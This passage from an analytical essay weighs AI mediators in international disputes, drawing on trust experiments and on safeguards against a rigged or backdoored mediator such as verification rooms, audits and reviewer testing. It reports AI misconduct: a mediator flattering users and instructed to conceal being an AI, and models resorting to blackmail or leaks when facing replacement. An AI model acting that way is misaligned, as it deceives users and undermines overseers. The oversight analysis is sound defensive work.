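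The AI also reduced negative emotion in the sellers' messages, from an average of 0.24 just before it stepped in to 0.18 just after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators made no significant difference. However, another language model scored the emotion. When Hale and Gratch checked its scores against human raters, they found moderate agreement on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but almost none on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The measure included all three emotions, so the result is most believable as a finding about anger.

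The evidence that AI mediators produce better deals is weaker. When the two sides had different priorities, so that a trade could help both, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to gain more in total than pairs with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The AI didn't clearly produce more agreements either. Disputes ended in a walkout 47% of the time with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The experiment would have needed about 340 disputes in each group to reliably detect a true gap of 11 points.

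About half of the disputes failed, compared with only about one in five when two people played the same scenario in earlier research. The AI buyer may therefore have been a tougher opponent than a person, and a mediator's effect on disputes with an AI may not carry over to disputes between two people.

The sellers learned which of the others had been machines only in a debriefing at the end. Sellers with an AI mediator had waited in an online lobby for about five minutes, much as they might have waited for a person. The experiment also gave every mediator a list of what each side cared about most, so the sellers never had to decide whether to confide in the mediator. In talks between states, learning those priorities is a large part of the mediator's job, and Fey and Ramsay argue that a party often has good reason to misrepresent them.

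*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, an earlier paper by Hale, Kim and colleagues, examined when and how an AI would step in. GPT-4, an older model, read 1,782 finished jersey disputes one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in a walkout and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement, although it wasn't told the outcomes. The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by the AI and one by a human novice in the same dispute, without revealing which was which. Seventy-one thought the AI's would be more effective, and 35 chose the human's. The 106 participants also rated the AI higher for timing (7.7 against 7.0 out of 10) and for the reasons it gave (7.5 against 6.6).

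Those 106 people were watching disputes that had already ended, so no intervention could change them. In a second study, Hale and colleagues put human mediators into 98 live disputes and found that outcomes were better when the mediator behaved more as a language model would have. That may mean the model chooses interventions well, but it may also mean that some disputes are easy and that people and models handle those in much the same way.

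### Advice on real conflicts

Anyone who advises on a war has to notice which facts are missing. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation that works on negotiations and political transitions, tested whether AI systems do this by giving six leading models three situations drawn from Syria, Sudan and Mexico (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025, *AI on the Frontline*). Two teams of five IFIT researchers marked each answer from 0 to 10 on ten standards, such as whether the model did basic due diligence before advising and disclosed the risks. The average score was 27 out of 100.

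IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same six brands and situations. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1, with no model reaching the pass mark of 50.

| Model | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

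Gemini fell from first place in the 2025 scores to fifth, and it was the only mediator that got worse. A government that had used the 2025 scores to choose its mediator would have picked Gemini.

Between the two tests, IFIT tried adding a paragraph to the question that told the models to follow some basic practices before giving advice. According to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025), the average score rose by 17.3 points, which is more than the models gained in the following year. Either the user or the developer can add such a paragraph to get better advice. But this also means that whoever writes a mediator's instructions greatly influences how it behaves, so rivals who inspected only the model's weights would miss much of what shapes its behavior.

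The failing marks are hard to compare with human performance, because no human mediators answered the same questions. IFIT's own staff marked the answers against their idea of good practice. In the follow-up test, described in IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, a "yes" on a standard earned 5 points and a "strong yes" 10. A model that met all ten standards adequately would therefore have scored 50 out of 100, and a busy human adviser replying to a single message might also score below that. The models were also advising one person, as Dmitriev's does, so they had no second party to treat fairly.

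### Trust before and after a conversation

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus did ask people how much they trusted their mediator. The paper deals with pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party for the talks. Thirty-eight students prepared for an argument with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked with an AI and 18 with a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. The study provides the comparison with trained mediators that the UNCITRAL presentation had found missing, at least for the preparatory stage.

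On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the AI rose from 2.80 to 3.47, and average trust in the human mediators rose from 3.09 to 3.73. The gains were about the same, so trust in the AI remained lower. But Bergen and Kraus tested only whether trust rose within each group, and the groups were too small to show whether it rose more in one than in the other. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between the two gains would be about two-thirds of a point, as large as the gains themselves.

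The lower starting point could also be chance. Even if it isn't, it may not reflect suspicion of machines, because the AI had instructions not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, and to admit it only if asked. Some of the 20 students may have thought they were typing to a person.

The AI was better than the professionals at working out what the students wanted, and its typical error was about a third smaller. It also flattered them more often, with praise or agreement in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI cared slightly more about the disputed issues than before (up 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a person cared less (down 0.36). A mediator who had this effect on both sides would send them into the talks more attached to their demands, though each side might like the mediator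 more.

Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to praise less and challenge more, and tested it on 22 other students. The share of affirming messages fell to 17%. Trust rose from 3.00 to 3.41, a smaller gain than before and one that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The sample is too small to show that flattery explains the difference, but a smaller gain is what one would expect if praise had produced some of the trust in the first version.

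The bigger limitation is that the roommates didn't exist, and the AI knew nothing about them. A student had no reason to fear that the AI would favour her roommate or pass on what she had said. Students were trusting a private coach, which is easier than trusting a mediator who will soon talk to the other side.

### The effect of knowing it is a machine

In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, participants read a heated online argument followed by a message from a facilitator, someone who steps in to steer a discussion. Everyone saw the same messages, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. People rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when they thought it was an AI. The researchers had thought people might see an AI facilitator as cold but competent.

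*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the text by varying both. The average trust scores were:

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Written by human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |

The AI label lowered a text's score by 0.11 to 0.14 points, but AI-written texts scored higher than human-written ones by about twice that much. AI texts labelled as AI therefore still scored higher than human texts labelled as human. If mediation worked the same way, the quality of a good AI mediator's work could outweigh the penalty for disclosing that it is an AI.

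The AI label seems to reduce emotional closeness more. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students answer a series of questions designed to turn strangers into friends, exchanging answers with a partner. Real students wrote some of the partners' answers, and a language model playing invented students wrote the rest. On the more personal questions, participants felt closer to the AI than to the real people, as long as they believed it was human. When they thought their partner was an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter replies, though some closeness still developed.

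A chatbot from early 2024 faked something similar to empathy well enough to do better than real people, although the mediators whom Gehrig and colleagues consulted suggested that nobody can fake empathy. The mediators may still be right when people know they are dealing with a machine, as two governments would if they had jointly inspected the system.

Dislike of AI mediators also seems to fade with use. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* found much less of it among people who had already encountered the AI facilitator. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), a larger experiment on court-attached mediation, put 1,000 people through an online case in which a chatbot might run the mediation, an AI might draft the settlement, or both. Participants were sceptical of AI at first, but noticeably less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. They often judged the AI's settlement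 plans to be fairer and more accurate than those drafted by people. But neither the chatbot nor the AI's draft significantly changed their willingness to accept the plan.

In that last result, people's opinion of the mediator changed, but they made the same decision about the plan. Accepting a plan is closer to what a government does than filling in a questionnaire about fairness, which is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only opinions, whether they favor AI or human mediators.

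People may be selective about which mediation tasks they hand over to AI. Choi's *Using AI in My Disputes?*, which drew on 12 interviews and a survey of 152 potential clients, found that potential clients were more comfortable with mediators who used AI to prepare than with those who used it during a session. Professionals at the CSIS workshop reached a similar conclusion. Both groups may have had the same reason, that there is more time to check the AI's work before a session.

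### What people will tell a machine

A mediator who relies on what the parties say needs them to disclose a lot. People could plausibly tell a machine more because it can't think badly of them, or less because they don't know where the information will go.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found that 5 of 15 people interviewed by a bot felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that people tended to reveal too much in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic, but all 188 participants talked to a chatbot, so it's unclear whether they would have told a person less. Letting them edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced how much personal detail they gave away without spoiling the data. Negotiators might want a similar chance to withdraw remarks, but this would protect them only if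 the mediator discarded the original.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found no sign that people are more willing to disclose health information to a chatbot than to a doctor. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ends with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to answer averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. It was significantly higher with the doctor in the room than with either alternative, but the difference between the online doctor and the chatbot was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). People may have been reluctant as much because the consultation was online as because they were talking to a machine. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the online doctor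 was human. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, that group averaged 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment with 22 adults, in which people told a chatbot more about themselves when they believed it was a person. The difference is in the same direction as in Alsaad and colleagues' averages.

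Only one of these studies, on hiring, had much at stake for the participants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews*, the AI's interviews contained more information relevant to the hiring decision, and the applicants it interviewed were more likely to get job offers. Chicago Booth adds that they were more likely to stay in the job.

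None of these experiments gave participants an opponent who would benefit from what they revealed, so the results provide little evidence about whether a delegation would tell an AI mediator its minimum terms. A negotiator wants to hide how little his government would settle for, whereas a job applicant wants the interviewer to know her strengths. People may be embarrassed about their mental health and find relief in a listener who can't judge them, but that wouldn't help a negotiator, who fears a leak.

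### After a visible mistake

How parties react to a mediator's mistakes can matter more than how often the mediator makes them. An older experiment found that people lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing the same forecasting error. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that mark images as AI-generated, cites this result and reports that its participants' trust was similarly fragile when a label was wrong.

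If negotiators react the same way, they could abandon an AI mediator that makes fewer mistakes than the person who replaces it. When Korchilov got a word wrong in 1990, Gorbachev corrected him and the talks went on. Negotiators might stop using a machine that made the same mistake. A party that wanted to escape the mediation could exploit this by publicising one bad translation.

The harsher reaction to a model's mistakes may be partly reasonable, because a model will probably repeat a mistake until someone fixes it, unlike a tired interpreter who slips. Forecasting experiments can't show how much of the lost confidence comes from prejudice and how much from a reasonable expectation that the mistake will recur. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with mediators.

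### High trust and trustworthiness

All the trust scores in these studies measure people's impressions of the mediator, which in several of the experiments clearly differed from how much trust it deserved. The model in Kleinert and colleagues' study won people over mainly by revealing more about itself, but the students whose lives it described were invented. Bergen and Kraus's flattering AI gained trust while making people less flexible. In the persuasion experiments, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

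Lower trust doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three warnings on 2,610 people who used an AI that flattered them. Telling them only that it was an AI had no measurable effect. Telling them that it was prone to flattery slightly lowered their trust in it and their opinion of its objectivity, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice or how understood and cared for they felt. A delegate could likewise be wary of an AI mediator and still accept the deal it favors.

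A delegate's good opinion is useful evidence only if an honest mediator is more likely to earn it than a rigged one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the mediator is faithful, and its delegates come back full of confidence. If an honest mediator would impress them 90% of the time and a rigged one 80% of the time, the government should raise its estimate only to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.72.

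If whoever rigged the system also trained it to be likeable, so that it impresses people 95% of the time, the government should lower its estimate slightly, to about 0.69. A charming human mediator poses the same problem, but a developer can measure how much people trust each version of a model and keep the most trusted one.

### From volunteers to delegations

There appears to be no survey of diplomats on whether they would accept an AI mediator or confide in one. The available opinions come from people who attend workshops on AI and mediation, who have usually thought about the subject more than their colleagues have. Experiments therefore have to substitute for that evidence, but they differ from diplomacy in several ways, some of which would lead them to overestimate diplomats' trust in an AI mediator and others to underestimate it.

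The participants had little to lose. A seller who trusted a bad mediator gave up $3 at most, so the potential loss, L, in the trust threshold was close to zero, and almost any mediator was worth trying. People who accept a chatbot's help when so little is at stake may refuse it in a dispute over a border. The participants also used the mediator only once, for a few minutes. A government that deals with the same system for years will be able to judge it by its record, but will also have more to fear from the information it has stored.

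The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the human mediators were novices, which makes the AI look better, but some of the AI systems were already old when the results came out, and newer ones would probably do better. The finding most likely to hold in higher-stakes negotiations is that AI can read a heated exchange, calm it down a little and suggest a sensible trade, because this depends much more on skill than on the stakes. Aversion to AI mediators may also fade with experience there, as it did in the experiments. If so, negotiators could become comfortable with AI mediators well before anyone can verify that the systems are honest.

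In the experiments with AI mediators, the researchers controlled the system, and none tested a mediator that someone had tampered with to favour one side. A more relevant experiment would give two teams real money to divide, secretly rig some of the mediators in favour of one team, and warn everyone that this might have happened. It would mainly measure whether people confided less in the rigged mediators than in the honest ones. Oestman and Wilson came closest with their biased monitor, but they told participants exactly how biased it was.

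## Arrangements that reduce the trust an AI mediator needs

Governments won't know how biased a real AI mediator is, so they need safeguards that work even if someone has rigged it. States developed six such safeguards for dealing with human intermediaries. Engineers can rebuild some of them for AI mediators, more easily for some tasks than for others.

### Interpreting with two machines

When leaders bring their own interpreters, each interpreter listens for the other's mistakes, and the same arrangement would work with AI. Each delegation would run its own system on its own computer, so nothing said would pass through the other side's hardware or a company's servers. Both systems would translate every sentence, and a program would compare the results. A second system would probably have caught Korchilov's slip in 1990, and the program could have displayed a warning before anyone replied.

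Suppose each system makes a serious mistake in one sentence out of 1,000, and the talks last 2,000 sentences. With one system, the leaders should expect two serious mistakes. If two systems make mistakes independently, both will get the same sentence wrong only once in a million sentences, so comparing their output will catch practically every mistake. But systems trained on similar data can share a flaw. If half of one system's mistakes also occur in the other, one of the two mistakes will go unnoticed on average. A human interpreter who is also listening would catch some of these shared mistakes, because people make mistakes for different reasons, such as tiredness.

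Two interpreters working for opposite sides can check each other because a translation can be compared with what the speaker said. In 1967, the Russian text settled what Kosygin had said. For this task, an AI system needs about as much trust as a person if each side brings its own interpreter. If two governments shared one AI interpreter, neither would have a check on it, just as Nixon had no check on Sukhodrev.

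### Carrying messages

Cryptography can expose any change a dishonest carrier makes to a message. The sender attaches a digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters a word. The recipient checks the signature and sends back a signed receipt. After Crypto AG, each government would want to do this on equipment it had made or inspected itself.

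The carrier could also publish a dated hash of each message, which would make any later change to the wording detectable without revealing the message. With these hashes, Iran could have proved what warning, if any, it sent through Switzerland before its attack on Israel in April 2024. But everyone would then know that a message had been sent.

A machine that only passes on signed text needs less trust than a diplomat, but it doesn't need to be intelligent. Governments would want AI to explain context, as the Swiss occasionally do, and the sender's signature doesn't cover explanations the carrier writes. The sender could insist on approving the exact explanation, in the recipient's language, before it goes out. An AI carrier would then need about as much trust as a human one.

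### A mediator on two sets of hardware

A mediator that proposes terms is harder to duplicate, because it works best when both sides tell it things they would not tell each other. If each government ran its own copy at home, each would hold the other's secrets.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that might help, although it is meant for verifying data centres and not for mediation. It would let a state check that a rival's data centre is keeping to an agreement about AI, for instance by running only permitted kinds of work. The design, nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter", assumes that rivals will never share a trusted chip. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In the Glass Perimeter, each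 side trusts only its own computers. The parts they both have to trust, such as optical fibres and splitters, contain no electronics that anyone could rig. It works roughly like this:

1. Everything that leaves the data centre passes through an optical splitter, which sends a copy of the light signal down a second fibre.
2. A computer belonging to the inspecting state, inside the building, receives the copy and calculates its hash. Only the hash goes to the inspecting state, and the owner of the data centre recalculates it first to make sure it contains nothing else.
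3. The inspecting state later chooses some of the hashes to audit. For each one, the owner puts the original request, the answer and the model into a sealed auditing room.
4. Computers belonging to both sides repeat the calculation there. The only thing that leaves the room is a verdict on whether the answer was genuine and within the rules.

Two governments could run an AI mediator in a sealed, guarded room in a neutral country. Each would bring its own computer, loaded with a model both had accepted. Each delegation would send in its confidential position over a one-way optical link, and each computer would work out a proposal from the two positions. A proposal would leave the room only if both computers had produced it word for word. A government that rigged its own computer could not slant the proposal or encode the rival's minimum terms in its wording, because the other computer would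 produce a different text.

Either government could still make its computer fail on purpose. Cankaya points out that each deliberate failure can carry one bit of information, so the two sides have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Neither government could take its computer home afterwards, because it would contain the other side's secrets.

It is also hard to get two computers to produce exactly the same words. Chips round numbers off as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total and, once in a while, a different word. Cankaya's solution is to record whatever affects the order, such as how many requests the chip was handling together, so that another computer can repeat the calculation exactly.

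If the model has a backdoor, both sides' copies will have it and their outputs will match. To detect it, each side would have to use a different model, but even two models without backdoors would word their proposals differently and often divide the gains differently. A proposed border can't be checked against an original text the way a translation can, so if a Russian system suggests one line and a Ukrainian system another, comparing them doesn't show whether either has a backdoor.

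Cankaya presents the design as a working draft with many unsolved problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that, with serious effort, rivals could verify rules for the AI in data centres in general within a few years. One scheme it describes includes a mutually verified data centre that would run calculations without exposing anyone's private information. If two rivals ever built one, it would be an obvious place to run an AI mediator.

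### Random audits

A government that can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of a system's exchanges contain a fault. The chance that n randomly chosen exchanges all turn out clean is

(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−fn).

This falls to 5% when fn is about 3. After n checks without a fault, the government can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n, which is about 1% for 300 checks and 0.03% for 10,000. The total number of exchanges hardly matters, so a few hundred checks a day can cover even a very busy data centre.

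That is good protection against someone who has to break the rules on a large scale, as a company secretly training a forbidden model would. But a mediator need betray only once. If a betrayal occurs once in 10,000 exchanges, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding it:

1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03.

If exactly one of 10,000 exchanges contained a betrayal, a government would have to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A 3% chance of discovery is also a weak deterrent. It makes cheating unprofitable only if the penalty is more than about 33 times the gain, and few penalties are that large when the gain is a province.

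An audit can find only the faults that the auditor recognises. Repeating a calculation proves that the agreed model wrote a clause, but not that the clause is fair. If auditors notice a slanted clause only half the time, 300 clean checks provide as much evidence as 150 checks that would catch every slanted clause, and the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 1% to 2%.

It makes more sense to concentrate the checking on the text of the agreement, because both governments can have lawyers read every clause, even if there are 100. The private conversations before it are harder to check because neither side can read what the mediator told the other in confidence. If a mediator exaggerated one side's readiness to fight, the only trace in the treaty might be that the other side had conceded too much. To detect this, someone would have to audit the conversations in a sealed room or wait until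 both governments were willing to release them.

Cankaya proposes storing the evidence from data centres so that inspectors could re-examine it later with better software. A cheat would then have to guess what future software might detect. But for a mediator, this conflicts with the promise to delete what the parties say. As a compromise, each government could keep its own half of the exchanges, and a shared list of hashes would show later whether anyone had changed them.

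### People who check the drafts

An AI mediator can do less damage if nothing it writes takes effect until a person adopts it, as when it drafts for a human mediator or makes non-binding proposals. The trust threshold is therefore lower, but how much lower depends on how well people check its work. In the earlier example, checks that caught 75% of betrayals lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. Checks that caught 25% would lower it only to 0.75.

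There seems to be no study of how carefully mediators check drafts written by AI. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because people kept following a flattering AI system's advice after being warned about it. A reliable system may make checking even less careful, since someone who has read 200 drafts without finding a serious mistake will probably read the next one quickly. A saboteur would want the backdoor to act at that point.

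A mediation team can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some in drafts. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way when the scanner adds a picture of a weapon to an ordinary suitcase. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted mistakes, they are catching about 75%, give or take 20 points. A colleague would have to remove the planted mistakes before a draft left the office. The estimate would apply to sabotage only if the planted clauses were as subtle as a saboteur's.

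Human control of the AI also gives a dishonest human more power. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about binding AI agents to international agreements, cites experiments in which people handed tasks to a machine or another person. Machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did, and some people got the machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. A mediator who wants to favour one side might need an assistant's help, and a human assistant might refuse or tell someone.

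An AI system working under a human mediator needs no more trust than a junior diplomat would when it drafts proposals from documents both sides have seen, because both governments can examine the text, ask their own advisers about it and reject it. A system that is given both sides' secrets currently needs more trust than a human mediator, because nobody has built the sealed room, and neither matching copies nor random audits are likely to reveal a bias in the model.

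### Judging compliance

Machines are well suited to sorting the evidence about a ceasefire. Both sides can run the same system on the same photographs and sensor readings, and people can check the originals when the results look odd. Nobody can rerun a human analyst's reasoning, so this part of the work requires less trust when a machine does it.

Declaring a breach is more dangerous. If the system reviews 1,000 incidents a month, nearly all innocent, and wrongly calls 1% of the innocent ones breaches, it will make about ten false accusations a month.

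Cankaya worries about the same thing in data centres. A mismatch between two calculations might be evidence of cheating, or it might be the result of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a chip's memory. If one side treats every fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the other side can cheat and blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps that disclose progressively more information and end with a decision on whether the problem was due to error or malice.

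A ceasefire could have a similar rule, under which the machine's finding only starts an inquiry and a joint team inspects the trucks before either side responds. A machine's finding that took effect at once would need more trust than a human monitor's, because human monitoring is normally slow enough for somebody to object.

### Enforcement

A machine needs the most additional trust when it can enforce an agreement by itself, because it can lock a weapons store or cut off money before anyone has read its reasons. A human officer with the same orders can hesitate, ask for confirmation or refuse.

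Rivals could limit this risk by using a program that makes no judgments and releases frozen funds only after both governments confirm that the agreed condition has been met. Such a program would require little trust, but either government could block the payment by withholding its confirmation. Algeria solved this problem in 1981 by certifying that the hostages had left. An AI system could take over that role, but a single wrong or rigged decision would then release the money.

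The other obvious limit is to require a person's approval before a machine uses force. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on something like this. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

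In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions or an agreement on them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks, and that neither has explained how it would work.

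Bessent described the agreement in two different ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An AI system that decided by itself to fire on one truck would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, and there is no text to show which rule the leaders accepted. The April ceasefire between the United States and Iran ran into the same problem over Lebanon. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target.

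The two governments have put other commitments about AI in writing. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said so in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, and that both issued statements afterward. Even a written promise of human control is hard to check, because nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer weighed a decision or just pressed the button.

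None of these commitments was about mediation, but the broader version of Bessent's rule would affect it. An AI system that enforced a ceasefire by disabling weapons would be making military decisions, so a person would have to take part in each decision. The rivals would then have to agree on whose officer would do this.

### States that bind their own agents

Rivals who can't agree on a shared enforcer could each restrict their own AI systems instead. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a treaty the government has designated. Under a ceasefire, both sides' drones would refuse orders to cross the ceasefire line. Neither side would have to give a shared system its secrets or control of its weapons.

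According to the article, this gives states a way to make promises that others can believe. If the restriction is built into the agent, the other side may need fewer inspections, which risk exposing military secrets. Agents that could not break a promise would also make longer-term commitments more credible, such as an offer by the country that leads in AI to share the benefits later.

States may also want treaty-following agents because ordinary ones could damage their reputation. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI "henchmen" that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it calculated that this would help its government. A rival state could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, and would probably assume someone had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press, and they may fear sanctions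 or prosecution. A henchman would have much less reason to hold back, so a government that meant to keep its word might find it harder to convince other states that it would.

The main objection is that the state making the promise also controls the agents. It could show its rival a thousand treaty-following agents and give the forbidden work to others without the restriction. A treaty could cover every agent a state uses, but the rival would then have to confirm that the state had no unrestricted agents, which is more work than inspecting one mediator. Cankaya's design has a similar gap, since it can't detect undeclared data centres.

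Checking would also be hardest for weapons that use AI, where a ceasefire needs it most, because few governments would let a rival examine the software in their drones. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes checks on data centres as promising, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons.

The agents might not obey the treaty either. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that developers struggle to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of limits. In tests, leading models have resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals, often despite direct instructions not to.

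Agents that obey a treaty would still have to interpret it. An American agent bound by the April ceasefire would have had to decide whether the ceasefire covered Lebanon, and an Iranian agent might have decided differently. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could apply the standard international rules for interpreting treaties, or that the parties could set up a body to settle disputes. Such a body would again put a third party between the rivals, who would have to decide whether to trust a person or a machine with the job.
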